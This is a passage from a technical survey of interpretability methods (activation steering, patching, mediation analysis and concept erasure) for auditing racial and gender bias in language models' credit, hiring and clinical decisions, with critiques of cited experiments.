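Suppose that adding $\mu$ once lowers every applicant's margin by 0.05. Adding it with a multiplier of 40 then lowers the margin by 2, and subtracting it with the same multiplier raises the margin by 2. Adding the vector turns a White-name approval with a margin of 1.5 into a denial at −0.5, while a White-name denial at −1.5 falls to −3.5 and stays denied. For a Black-name approval with a margin of 1.5, subtracting the vector raises the margin to 3.5, so the application stays approved. A vector that represented low income would produce the same pattern, because lowering the margin can't turn a denial into an approval.

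If both sets of approvals had flipped to denials, the result would have counted as symmetry under the experiment's design. But one would expect the same result if large pushes in either direction simply damaged the model's calculation.

The White-name approvals should therefore match the Black-name denials, and Tripathy and Buckmann compare the two in their discussion. In the example, a Black-name denial at −1.5 would rise to 0.5 and flip. The real denials hardly flipped, which is the study's best evidence of asymmetry.

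However, whether a denial flips also depends on how far it starts from the threshold. A denial at −5 would rise only to −3 and stay a denial. The model denied about 70 of the 100 applications in each group, and its average margins were negative for low credit scores, so many denials may have been far from the threshold. The study does not match the two groups by starting margin. But some denials were presumably close to the threshold, so distance alone probably doesn't explain a complete absence of flips.

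Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, show how much the starting point can matter. They built a competence vector by taking the average activation on experts' sentences and subtracting the average on novices' sentences ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). They then added or subtracted the vector while three models judged 111 CVs for an IT job. The table gives the percentage of candidates each model would hire.

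| Model | Pushed towards novice | No steering | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate started near 50 per cent, and the two pushes had almost equal and opposite effects. Llama-3-8B already hired nearly everyone, so its rate could fall much further than it could rise. Gemma-2-9B's rate could have risen by more than 20 points but did not rise at all, so even a vector unrelated to race can have a one-sided effect that a ceiling does not explain.

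One-sided steering also occurs in other domains. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found it easier to steer models towards English than away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English, but no consistent preference between Chinese and Spanish. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) found it easier to steer the weather in generated prose from calm to storm than from storm to calm. An asymmetry between White and Black names is therefore not, by itself, a sign that training has left a prejudice in the model.

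### Forty times the effect of a name

At each layer, $\mu$ is the average change that a name swap produces at the last token, so a multiplier of 1 represents a typical swap. The smallest multiplier in the experiment was 5, and nearly complete flipping required a multiplier of 40. Since $\mu$ is about 1 per cent of the size of the activations, the largest steering vector was roughly 40 per cent as long as the activation it changed.

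That is large for this model. Sadeghi and Becker steered it at layer 21, in the middle of the range of layers where the mortgage decisions flipped. Their standard push was about 1 per cent of the activation's length, and their largest was 8 per cent. In their other two models, they used pushes ten times as large relative to the activations.

If the effect of $\mu$ is proportional to its multiplier, a vector that lowers the margin by 2 at a multiplier of 40 lowers it by only 0.05 at a multiplier of 1. A gap that small would change very few decisions and be easy to miss when comparing average margins. If the effect isn't proportional, the flips may depend on activations that no applicant's name would produce.

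The result could also come from a penalty that the model normally offsets, like the one in the three-unit network described earlier. After a push at the last token, later layers can still read the White name from its place in the prompt, so the push might add the penalty without the calculation that usually cancels it. In that case, the margin should already fall at a multiplier of 1. Measuring the margin at that multiplier would be the most direct test of whether the model reaches equal decisions through unequal processing.

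A large push might also change decisions whatever its direction. The reversed vector is a partial check, because it has the same length as the original. It hardly affected the Black-name approvals, so the flips were not just damage from a large push. But a random vector could also happen to lower the margin, and its reverse would then raise it. To show that the effect is specific to the racial difference, the researchers would have to compare that vector with many random vectors of the same length.

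In Srivastav's language experiments, the language vector at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B raised the share of Chinese characters in the model's English output from almost nothing to 99.4 per cent, while a random vector of the same length raised it to only 2.7 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) asked a model yes-or-no questions under 16 sets of instructions and replaced the vector for a concept with noise of the same length. The noise had almost no effect except under one set, where it raised the probability of "yes" by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 45.1 for the real vector.

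Steering in a random direction affects borderline cases most. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. In Gemma, this changed 18 per cent of uncertain wrong answers to "I don't know", but only 2 per cent of confident wrong ones. At higher strengths, steering in a random direction also affected uncertain answers far more than confident ones. If Gemma's approvals had smaller margins than its denials, random steering could produce some of the difference between them.

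Some layers are also more sensitive than others to any change. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures this by adding ten small random vectors at a layer and calculating how much the rest of the model amplifies them. Applying this test to Gemma's mortgage decisions would show whether layers 18 to 24 respond to race in particular or to almost any change.

Strong steering can produce the desired answer while destroying the model's ability to do the task. When Srivastav steered Qwen strongly enough, it replied in Chinese to all 200 questions in a science quiz but gave a valid final answer to none. The forced choice between A and B can hide a similar failure, because the model must pick one even if it would otherwise write nonsense. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore also tracked the combined probability of the two letters.

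They did not report swapping the letters. The version of Gemma without instruction training approved every application, probably because "A" is the more common token. A vector that made the model favour "B" over "A" would produce denials even if it had nothing to do with credit.

### Shorter placebos and longer late-layer vectors

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same group, either both White or both Black. The resulting difference vectors were much shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the activations, and they flipped far fewer approvals. This shows that the average difference between the two lists is larger than the differences within them. Whether a racial difference has more influence than another difference of the same length remains unclear, because the researchers applied the multipliers to the original vectors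 and do not report matching their lengths. At the same multiplier, such as 40, a shorter vector changes the activations less.

Averaging may partly explain why the same-race vector is short. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that two equal and opposite differences average to zero. If each same-race pair contains two names in random order, a change from Emily to Anne in one pair cancels a change from Anne to Emily in another. The average will then be close to zero even if each name has a strong effect.

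A fairer placebo would divide the 15 White names into fixed groups of seven and eight, and always subtract the same group from the other. There are 6,435 ways to divide them, so the researchers could compute many placebo vectors, scale them to the length of the racial vector, and compare the flip rates.

The length of the difference vector also affects the cross-layer experiment. The vector was longest in the late layers, but adding it there hardly changed any decisions. To test whether it still carried information relevant to credit, Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24. At a multiplier of only 10, the vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 White-name approvals, and the vector from layer 44 also flipped more decisions than layer 24's own. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model keeps a strong racial signal in its late layers but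 has learned not to use it.

The higher flip rates may again be due to the vectors' length. The difference vector was only beginning to grow at layer 24, while in the late layers its length reached about 1,200. A vector four times as long gives the same size of push with a multiplier of 10 as the shorter one gives with 40. The experiment shows that layer 24 responds to something in the late vectors, but not that their signal is stronger relative to their length.

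Late steering could also have a weak effect without any mechanism that suppresses race, because the answer may already be fixed at the last token by then. With only a few layers left, a steering vector has to point roughly along the difference between the outputs for "A" and "B" to change the decision.

### Qwen and Llama

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models made equal decisions on the 1,500 pairs, and both had difference vectors that grew through the layers.

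In Qwen, the asymmetry was reversed. Steering worked best when the researchers pushed applications with Black-associated names towards the White mean, and it worked in later layers than in Gemma. They take this to mean that each model suppresses racial information in its own way. However, if training data had simply taught both models to associate Black names with bad credit, we would expect the asymmetry to run the same way in both. The reversal also fits a simpler explanation, that a very large push along a mixed vector shifts the margin in a direction that varies from model to model.

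In Llama, steering did not reliably change decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 0.5, so the model was no longer following the instruction to answer with one of those letters. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model may be too small. But at suitable layers and strengths, Srivastav steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 fully from English to Chinese and back without the output breaking down.

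The strength of the push is a more likely cause. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the length of activations varies so much between layers and models that a fixed strength can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. It sets the push as a fraction of the activation's own length:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\hat{v}$$

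Here $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, so $\alpha=0.1$ always means a push of 10 per cent. This rule let the researchers test whether Llama responds to a gentler push and whether Gemma and Qwen still differ when the pushes are equally large.

### What is in the vector?

The vector reflects every average difference between the two lists of names, including hints of class, region and age. Comparing names within each list doesn't solve the problem, because the typical White name may still suggest a higher income than the typical Black name. Steering towards the Black mean could therefore lower the margin partly because it shifts the representation towards a poorer applicant.

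Tripathy and Buckmann looked for racial features using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They estimated how much each feature's activity varied with the race associated with the name, after accounting for credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county. None of the features that varied most was recognisably connected to race. The researchers suggest that race may be spread over many features or that the dictionaries may be too small. The vector may also contain little that is specifically about race, which would produce this result too.

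An auditor could vary race and class separately. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a mortgage audit, uses real applications and changes the neighbourhood's income level and percentage of minority residents instead of the applicant's name. Changing these one at a time would give one difference vector for class and another for race. The auditor could then check which of the two the name vector resembles and which one changes decisions.

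*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) found that names can also affect how a model uses the rest of an application. The applicant's checking account explained 15 per cent of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's credit decisions when the prompts had no names and 22 per cent when they did. Stating the applicant's gender changed these shares by no more than two percentage points in any of the four models tested.

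### Steering within the normal range

Cyberey and colleagues set the strength of steering by the range that each model shows on ordinary text. They first remove whatever signal the input already carries along the vector, then add a chosen amount:

$$h'=(h-\rho\,\hat{v})+\lambda v$$

Here $\rho$ is the input's position along the vector, measured from the average for neutral texts, and $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. The researchers set the length of $v$ so that $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 covers the range in a set of validation texts. They steer every input to eleven points in this range and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope shows how much the output depends on the attribute.

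They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 German loan applicants. Changing the stated gender from male to female lowered the predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.69 percentage points. The slope from steering was much larger, at −5.11 points. When they replaced the stated gender with first names that nearly always belong to women or nearly always to men, the gap was 4.26 points in the same direction. The test with names therefore confirmed a dependence on gender that steering had found and the test with stated gender had missed. The mortgage study has no such confirmation from realistic inputs. Changes to the prompt and light fine-tuning did lead Gemma to make unequal decisions, but fine-tuning can also create a bias that was not there before.

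The same method gave a more troubling result when the models judged defendants from a sample of their speech. Steering Llama towards the Black end of a race vector raised its conviction rate slightly, with a slope of 3.21 points. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.44 points less often than White ones. The other three models showed the same reversal. Either stating the race triggers a correction that steering does not, or the vector, which came from differences in dialect, represents something other than race itself. Auditors therefore can't assume that steering along a race vector has the same effect as changing the race stated in the prompt.

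### A stricter experiment

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could ask vendors for steering tests. These tests would need to separate the effect of race from the effects of steering strength and the applicant's distance from the decision threshold. Researchers would compute the steering vector from one set of names and test it on others, with "A" meaning approve in half the prompts and deny in the other half. They would include a multiplier of 1 and increase it only within the range that real applications cover.

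They would also steer every application in both directions, whatever the model's original decision, and record the change in margin. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering effects vary widely between inputs and often go the opposite way from the one intended. A flip rate hides this. With margins, the researchers could compute an asymmetry score:

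$$A(\alpha)=\overline{M(h_W+\alpha\mu)-M(h_W)}\;+\;\overline{M(h_B-\alpha\mu)-M(h_B)}$$

Here $M(h)$ is the margin when the model continues from activation $h$, and the bars denote averages over applications. $A$ is zero if pushing White-name applications towards the Black mean lowers the margin by as much as the reverse push raises it for Black-name applications. The researchers would group applications by starting margin and calculate the score for each group, because a push may have less effect when the model is already certain.

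They would then compare the result with hundreds of random and same-race vectors of the same length. At each steering strength, they would check that the model still gives most of its probability to "A" and "B", and that its predictions on unrelated text barely change. Patching between the two matched applications is a less disruptive alternative that needs no multiplier.

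## Tracing the route from attribute to decision by patching

Patching compares the two versions of an application and needs no multiplier. An auditor runs the model on the version with name A, then on the version with name B, and records the activations each time. The auditor then runs version A again, but overwrites the activations at one site with those recorded from version B. The site might be a whole layer, one attention head or the position of a single word. If the score changes, that site passes some of the difference between the names on to the decision. Repeating this at every site shows the route the difference takes.

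The strongest push in the mortgage experiment was forty times the average difference between names, whereas a patch inserts the difference at its natural size, using numbers the model itself produced. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, explain that changing only one or a few tokens between the two prompts also keeps the model's internal state within its normal range. Setting a component to zero does not ensure this, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, treats zeroing as outside the normal range by construction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing tokens, based on tentative evidence that some other ways of altering a prompt make models behave abnormally.

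A patched run still mixes the two prompts, because one site holds the activation from name B while the rest of the model processes name A. The prompts must also line up position by position, which is easiest when both names have the same number of tokens.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let $f(x,z)$ be the score when the model reads application $x$ and one component is set to $z$. Left alone, the component takes the value $h(x)$. If the swap turns $x$ into $gx$, three effects follow:

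$$\mathrm{TE}=f(gx,h(gx))-f(x,h(x))$$

$$\mathrm{NDE}=f(gx,h(x))-f(x,h(x))$$

$$\mathrm{NIE}=f(x,h(gx))-f(x,h(x))$$

An ordinary attribute swap measures the total effect (TE). For the natural direct effect (NDE), the name changes but the component keeps its old value, so only routes that bypass the component can change the score. For the natural indirect effect (NIE), the name stays the same and a patch sets only the component to its new value.

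Suppose a model gives these probabilities of approval in two ordinary runs and two patched ones:

| Name in the prompt | Component from A's run | Component from B's run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The ordinary runs both give 0.60, so the total effect is zero and the model has output parity. But the direct effect is 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. Name B helps the applicant directly and hurts them equally through the component, so the effects cancel, as in the earlier three-unit network. A model that ignored names would have 0.60 in all four cells.

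The two effects add up to the total here, but they don't always. If the bottom-left cell were 0.62, the direct effect would be +0.02 and the indirect effect −0.10, which sum to −0.08, while the total would still be zero. The discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{TE}-\mathrm{NDE}-\mathrm{NIE}=\big[f(gx,h(gx))-f(gx,h(x))\big]-\big[f(x,h(gx))-f(x,h(x))\big]$$

It is zero only if changing the component has the same effect on the score under either name. It also depends on the score's scale, since effects that add exactly in logits generally do not add in probabilities.

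A small total effect does not limit how much a single component can do, because the effects of different components can cancel. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked Mistral-7B to predict how different groups of Americans answer survey questions. Replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2 per cent of their error. Robbani treats such a shift as an upper limit on the effect of patching. For one pair of attributes, religion and party, patching all 32 attention heads in layer 11 moved the predictions by 170 per cent of that limit. Cancellation could produce such a figure, but this result was too noisy to distinguish from zero.

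### Gender bias in GPT-2

These effects come from the statistics of medical treatment. A drug might help a patient directly and also cause headaches, for which the patient takes aspirin, which then affects recovery. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the same analysis to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. Researchers can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention, but they can't observe how the same patient would have fared without the drug.

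They measured bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical word divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the same ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the occupation as well as changing the gender, so it is not an attribute swap. Their tests of attention come closer to one. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they changed "she" to "he" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming".

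In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, patching ten attention heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12. The heads also worked largely independently. Across the versions of GPT-2, the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3 per cent.

The results for neurons were different. Patching about 4 per cent of them was enough to match the effect of patching them all, but their separate effects summed to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when the researchers patched them at once. An auditor who patched one neuron at a time could wrongly conclude that nothing in the model carried much gender information.

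### How concentrated is the route?

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for bias in the connections between components of GPT-2 and Llama 2. Patching each connection would take too long, so they used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For nationality, they gave the models openings such as "Afghan people are so" and checked whether the likely next words were positive or negative. For gender, they used sentences about occupations.

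They describe the bias as highly localised, but to lower the bias score by 90 per cent they had to remove as many as 40 per cent of the connections in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, and 60 per cent in GPT-2 Large. The important connections did cluster by layer, mostly in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small and in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 of Llama 2.

The set of connections was also unstable. Adding "As expected" to the start of the nationality sentences barely changed their meaning, but few of the most important connections stayed the same. The connections for gender were more consistent across wordings. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences, also changed the nationality connections. An auditor therefore can't assume that a route found with one prompt applies to another prompt, or to the same model after an update.

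The connections also affect performance on other tasks. When Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations along the top 400 connections in GPT-2 Small, nationality bias fell by 36 per cent, but performance at judging whether sentences were grammatical also fell, by 23 per cent. In GPT-2 Large, the same kind of intervention increased the bias by 9 per cent for one wording.

Two other studies show the route more clearly. Poonia and Jain told small Llama and Qwen models to answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "white student". In Llama 3.2 1B, the feedforward steps in layers 1 to 3 and the attention steps in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. The early feedforward steps had no direct effect on the output. They seem to build a representation at the identity word, which attention later carries to the answer.

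*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traced gender through five models that rank documents for a search query. The difference between male, female and neutral versions of a document was already present in the word vectors, and in most of the models it reached the score through a few attention heads in the last layers. These heads also carried word matches between the query and the document. Disabling them reduced the differences in score, but not in some of the worst cases. In those, the neutral version scored higher partly because it contained a word from the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?"

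An auditor who chooses where to patch by reading activations can also pick the wrong site. In Robbani's study, the activations of one attention head tracked real differences of opinion between groups for all six pairs of attributes, but patching that head alone never moved the predictions significantly towards the target group's real answers. For race and religion, it moved them away from those answers in all 12 pairs of groups.

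### Gender and race in clinical text

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to describe imaginary patients. The model made 94 per cent of patients with multiple sclerosis female, compared with about 76 per cent in US data. The researchers recorded the feedforward activation at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and patched it into the last part of the disease's name. The patch had the strongest effect at layer 18.

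At its natural strength, however, the patch did not change the patients' gender. Multiplying the activation by two or more made all the patients male and kept the text fluent. The experiment therefore shows that layer 18 can control gender, but scaling the activation loses some of the advantage of patching over steering.

Race was more spread out across layers than gender. Patching affected it in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer changed race less reliably than gender, even when the patch was scaled up. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better.

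They then tested a clinical judgement by taking 1,000 hospital summaries for women with anxiety, replacing gendered words with "patient", and asking OLMo whether the patient was at risk of depression. They patched in an activation for "Male" or "Female", this time at the end of the prompt and at twice its natural size. OLMo judged patients to be at risk 3.5 percentage points more often with the female patch than with the male one. The gap between the Black and White patches was 8.25 points, but it varied across four wordings of the question, with a spread of 5.8 points.

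Stating the attribute in the prompt gave gaps in the same directions, 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. This agreement makes the result more credible than the earlier courtroom result, where steering race and stating it had opposite effects. An ordinary attribute swap also reveals these gaps, so they are not hidden inequality. Depression is diagnosed more often in women, so the gender gap may partly reflect real diagnosis rates.

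### Race in a tabular transformer

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) connects these methods to counterfactual fairness. It studies TabPFN v2, a 12-layer transformer that reads a table of labelled cases and predicts the label of a new row. One dataset, UTICalc, covers 1,686 young children and helps doctors decide who needs a urine test for an infection. The other, COMPAS, covers 6,172 defendants in Florida and records whether they reoffended within two years. Both datasets record race as either Black or not Black.

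For each person, the researchers made one version with only race flipped and another in which a small Llama model also changed whatever it predicted race would affect. The Llama model stands in for the causal model that counterfactual fairness requires. The researchers discarded any of its versions that conflicted with causal links an algorithm had inferred from the data, which left 271 of 398 for UTICalc and 2,853 of 3,696 for COMPAS.

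To find the layers that mattered, they set each layer's contribution to zero in turn and measured how much the average change in prediction between the two versions shrank. Zeroing layer 10 had the largest effect, but it shrank the change by only 1.6 per cent. The figure was 1.3 per cent for layer 9 and 0.4 per cent or less for every other layer, so the 12 results add up to at most about 7 per cent. Removing any one layer leaves nearly all of the effect in place. The layers may be redundant, or the information may travel along the residual stream from the input. Either way, they did not locate a race mechanism in layer 10.

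They still steered at layer 10, using the difference between the two versions' activations. The table shows the change in the total effect, measured in probability, at their chosen strength of 75.

| Source of the steering vector | Tested on UTICalc | Tested on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| UTICalc, plain flips | −0.154 | −0.089 |
| COMPAS, plain flips | −0.125 | +0.165 |
| UTICalc, model-written | −0.021 | −0.018 |
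| COMPAS, model-written | −0.088 | −0.046 |

The effect of race fell in seven of the eight settings. It rose when Anderson and colleagues applied the vector from COMPAS flips to COMPAS itself, although weaker steering with the same vector had reduced it slightly. They suspect that the flips left unchanged other features that correlate strongly with race. The vector from UTICalc flips gave the largest reduction but lowered accuracy by four to six percentage points. Vectors from model-written versions lowered accuracy by at most two points, perhaps because those records were more realistic, though the samples also differed in size.

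Vectors from one task usually worked on the other, which suggests that the model represents race in a way that both tasks share. Alternatively, strong steering may move every prediction towards 0 or 1, which would shrink any difference between two versions of a person. This would fit the result in one setting, where steering changed the probabilities but none of the predicted labels. The steering may also have been very strong. If normalisation leaves each of an activation's 192 numbers with a typical size of 1, the activation has a length of about 14, far below the steering strength of 75. Comparing the results with those from random vectors of the same length would help to distinguish between these explanations.

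The reductions came mainly from the direct effect, while the indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several settings. In a model where the two effects originally cancelled out, reducing only one would create a gap in the decisions.

### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text gives an attribute another route to the decision. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step, on questions about gender stereotypes. The correct answer was always that the question did not give enough information. Reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 43 to 76 per cent for Llama3-8B on one benchmark, but lowered it from 82 to 75 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on another.

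Pearman and colleagues then examined three related models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ. Certain clusters of attention heads attended more to whichever option the model chose, whether it was the stereotypical one or the opposite. With reasoning, attention became more balanced, but probes could still predict from the activations which kind of answer the model would choose. They conclude that the bias remained in the model's representations.

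The probe results are weaker evidence than this suggests. A model has to represent its answer before giving it, so a successful probe may have detected the upcoming answer rather than a lasting bias. The probes' accuracy also generally fell with reasoning in two of the models and rose in the third. The study used no patching, so it can't show whether the heads that became more balanced influenced the answers.

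Patching is harder here because the model may write different reasoning for each name, so the positions no longer line up. An auditor could instead patch the whole text as one component. The auditor would give the model application A with the reasoning it wrote for application B, after removing the names from that reasoning, to measure the indirect effect through the text.

### Patching in both directions

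Researchers usually call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. Patching from clean to corrupted shows what restores a behaviour, and patching the other way shows what breaks it, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains. In a fairness audit, neither applicant is the corrupted version of the other, so the auditor has no reason to prefer one direction. For matched applications $a$ and $b$, the two patches at a site have the effects

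$$\delta_A=f(a,h(b))-f(a,h(a)),\qquad \delta_B=f(b,h(a))-f(b,h(b))$$

If the model treats the groups alike, swapping A and B throughout the experiment cannot change the result, so $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ must be equal in both sign and size. In the table of approval probabilities earlier in this section, $\delta_A$ is −0.10 and $\delta_B$ is +0.10. The model fails the test because the component's B value lowers the score under either name.

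Suppose the bottom-left cell were 0.50 instead of 0.70. Both patches would then lower the score by 0.10. The model would be less willing to approve anyone whose name and internal signal conflict, but it would treat the two groups identically. An auditor who only patched B into A would see −0.10 whether the cell was 0.50 or 0.70, and so could not distinguish the two cases.

Two averages separate these possibilities:

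$$D=\frac{\delta_A-\delta_B}{2},\qquad M=\frac{\delta_A+\delta_B}{2}$$

$D$ measures how much more favourable the component's B value is than its A value, and $M$ measures the effect of mixing the two names. The original table has $D=-0.10$ and $M=0$, while the altered one has $D=0$ and $M=-0.10$. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total exactly when $M=0$.

Vig and colleagues do report both directions. For every attention head and every example in one of their pronoun datasets, they compared the effect of inserting the changed attention with the effect of restoring the original. The two effects were nearly equal and opposite on average, with a slope of 1.04, although the fit left 22 per cent of the variation unexplained. They made this comparison to check that direct and indirect effects add up. It tests $M$, but does not show whether a model treats two matched applicants alike.

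The other studies did not make this comparison. Poonia and Jain patched only from a persona that answered correctly to one that answered wrongly. Van Koevering and Field patched activations from the direct style into requests in the style associated with women and found the largest changes in early layers, but did not try the reverse. Chen and colleagues always patched towards the higher-scoring document, whichever gender it described. Chandna and colleagues used neutral or meaningless words in place of an opposite group. Anderson and colleagues computed both patched runs to measure direct and indirect effects, but did not compare the two directions.

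Ahsan and colleagues patched gender in both directions, but used different diseases for each. An activation from "preeclampsia", a condition of pregnancy, raised the share of women among imaginary colon cancer patients from 8 to 96 per cent without being scaled up. The patches from "Male" and "prostate" had to be scaled up before they reliably changed patients with mostly female conditions to male. The difference could be a real asymmetry in OLMo, or "preeclampsia" may produce a stronger signal. Patching in both directions within the same disease, with activations from matched sentences, would give a fairer comparison.

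An audit would also need pairs of names from the same group, to measure $D$ when race or gender does not change. If the model uses different heads for the two groups, the auditor has to patch both heads together, because the argument for $\delta_A=\delta_B$ assumes that the swap maps the patched site to itself. For the 1,500 mortgage pairs and Gemma's 48 layers, patching one layer at a time in both directions would take 144,000 runs, each producing a single token.

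## Removing the attribute and watching the decisions

Patching tests one route through the model at a time. Erasure removes or neutralises the part of the activations that carries the attribute, and the auditor then checks which decisions change. Researchers have mostly used erasure to correct biased models, but auditors can also use the results to help judge whether a model handles two groups symmetrically.

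### From projection to affine editing

The simplest method, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues used on pictures of workers, deletes the part of an activation $h$ that lies along a direction $u$ of length 1. This puts every input at zero along $u$, but zero is not necessarily neutral. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from the origin, so deletion can move them to a place the model never normally uses. Their alternative, affine concept editing, chooses the destination. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the groups' mean activations and $r=m_A-m_B$, the edit is

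$$h'=h-\mathrm{proj}_r(h)+\mathrm{proj}_r(m_B)+\alpha r$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_r$ is the part of a vector along $r$. Setting $\alpha=0$ puts every input at group B's mean along this direction, $\alpha=1$ puts it at group A's, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$ puts it halfway between. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, use the midpoint:

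$$h'=h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u,\qquad b=\tfrac12\,(m_A\cdot u+m_B\cdot u)$$

Setting $b=0$ instead gives simple deletion.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with $m_A=(8,6)$ and $m_B=(5,2)$. The difference is $(3,4)$, so $u=(0.6,0.8)$. The two means lie at 9.6 and 4.6 along $u$, and their midpoint is $b=7.1$. The table shows the same application under a name from each group.

| | Name from A | Name from B |
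|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (9, 5) | (6, 1) |
| After deletion | (3.36, −2.52) | (3.36, −2.52) |
| After the midpoint edit | (7.62, 3.16) | (7.62, 3.16) |

Deletion and the midpoint edit both make the two versions identical, but deletion moves them by 9.4 and 4.4, while the midpoint edit moves them by only 2.3 and 2.7. Deletion also makes the second coordinate negative. If the next layer applied ReLU, it would set that coordinate to zero and lose any other information the coordinate carried about the applicant.

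### What equal averages leave behind

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same mean activation. It also derives the edit that makes these means equal while changing the activations least on average.

The edit in the example meets this condition, but the one Karvonen and Marks applied generally does not. They first divide each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's standard deviation, which changes the editing direction. With standard deviations of 1 and 4, a mean difference of $(3,4)$ gives the editing direction $(3,1)$, and editing along it leaves a difference of $(-0.9,2.7)$ between the group means. A probe might still recover the attribute, so the evidence for their method has to come from the model's decisions.

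Two groups can also have equal means even when the model represents their equally qualified members differently. Suppose 75 per cent of applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 25 per cent in group B. After erasure, one coordinate might be 1 for qualified members of A and −1 for unqualified members of A, but 2 for qualified members of B and 0 for unqualified members of B. Both groups average 0.5, yet a model that uses this coordinate to score merit would rank qualified members of B above equally qualified members of A.

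He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a yes-or-no task is associated with a two-valued attribute. No edit can equalise the means both overall and among people with the same task label without also removing the linear signal for the task. In chest X-rays, where chest tubes were strongly associated with the diagnosis, the researchers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis after applying LEACE. Matched pairs avoid the conflict because each application appears under both names, which makes race independent of qualifications. With real applicant records, an auditor would have to compare the means among equally qualified people. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also warns that erasure does not guarantee fairness, because an attribute can be entangled with content the task needs.

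### Parity that disappears in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks began with a hiring test that models usually pass. They took more than a hundred real CVs from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns to suggest Black or White men and women, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, text about its culture from its careers page, and usually the job's location. Some versions also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent.

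The table gives results for the four open-weight models, averaged over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points. The realistic prompts in this table describe jobs at Meta and omit the top-10-per-cent rule.

| Model | Interviewed, simple prompt (%) | Gap | Interviewed, realistic prompt (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
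| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2 | 0.5 | 79.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8 | 0.5 | 83.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6 | −0.7 | 53.5 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9 | 1.9 | 39.7 | 11.6 |

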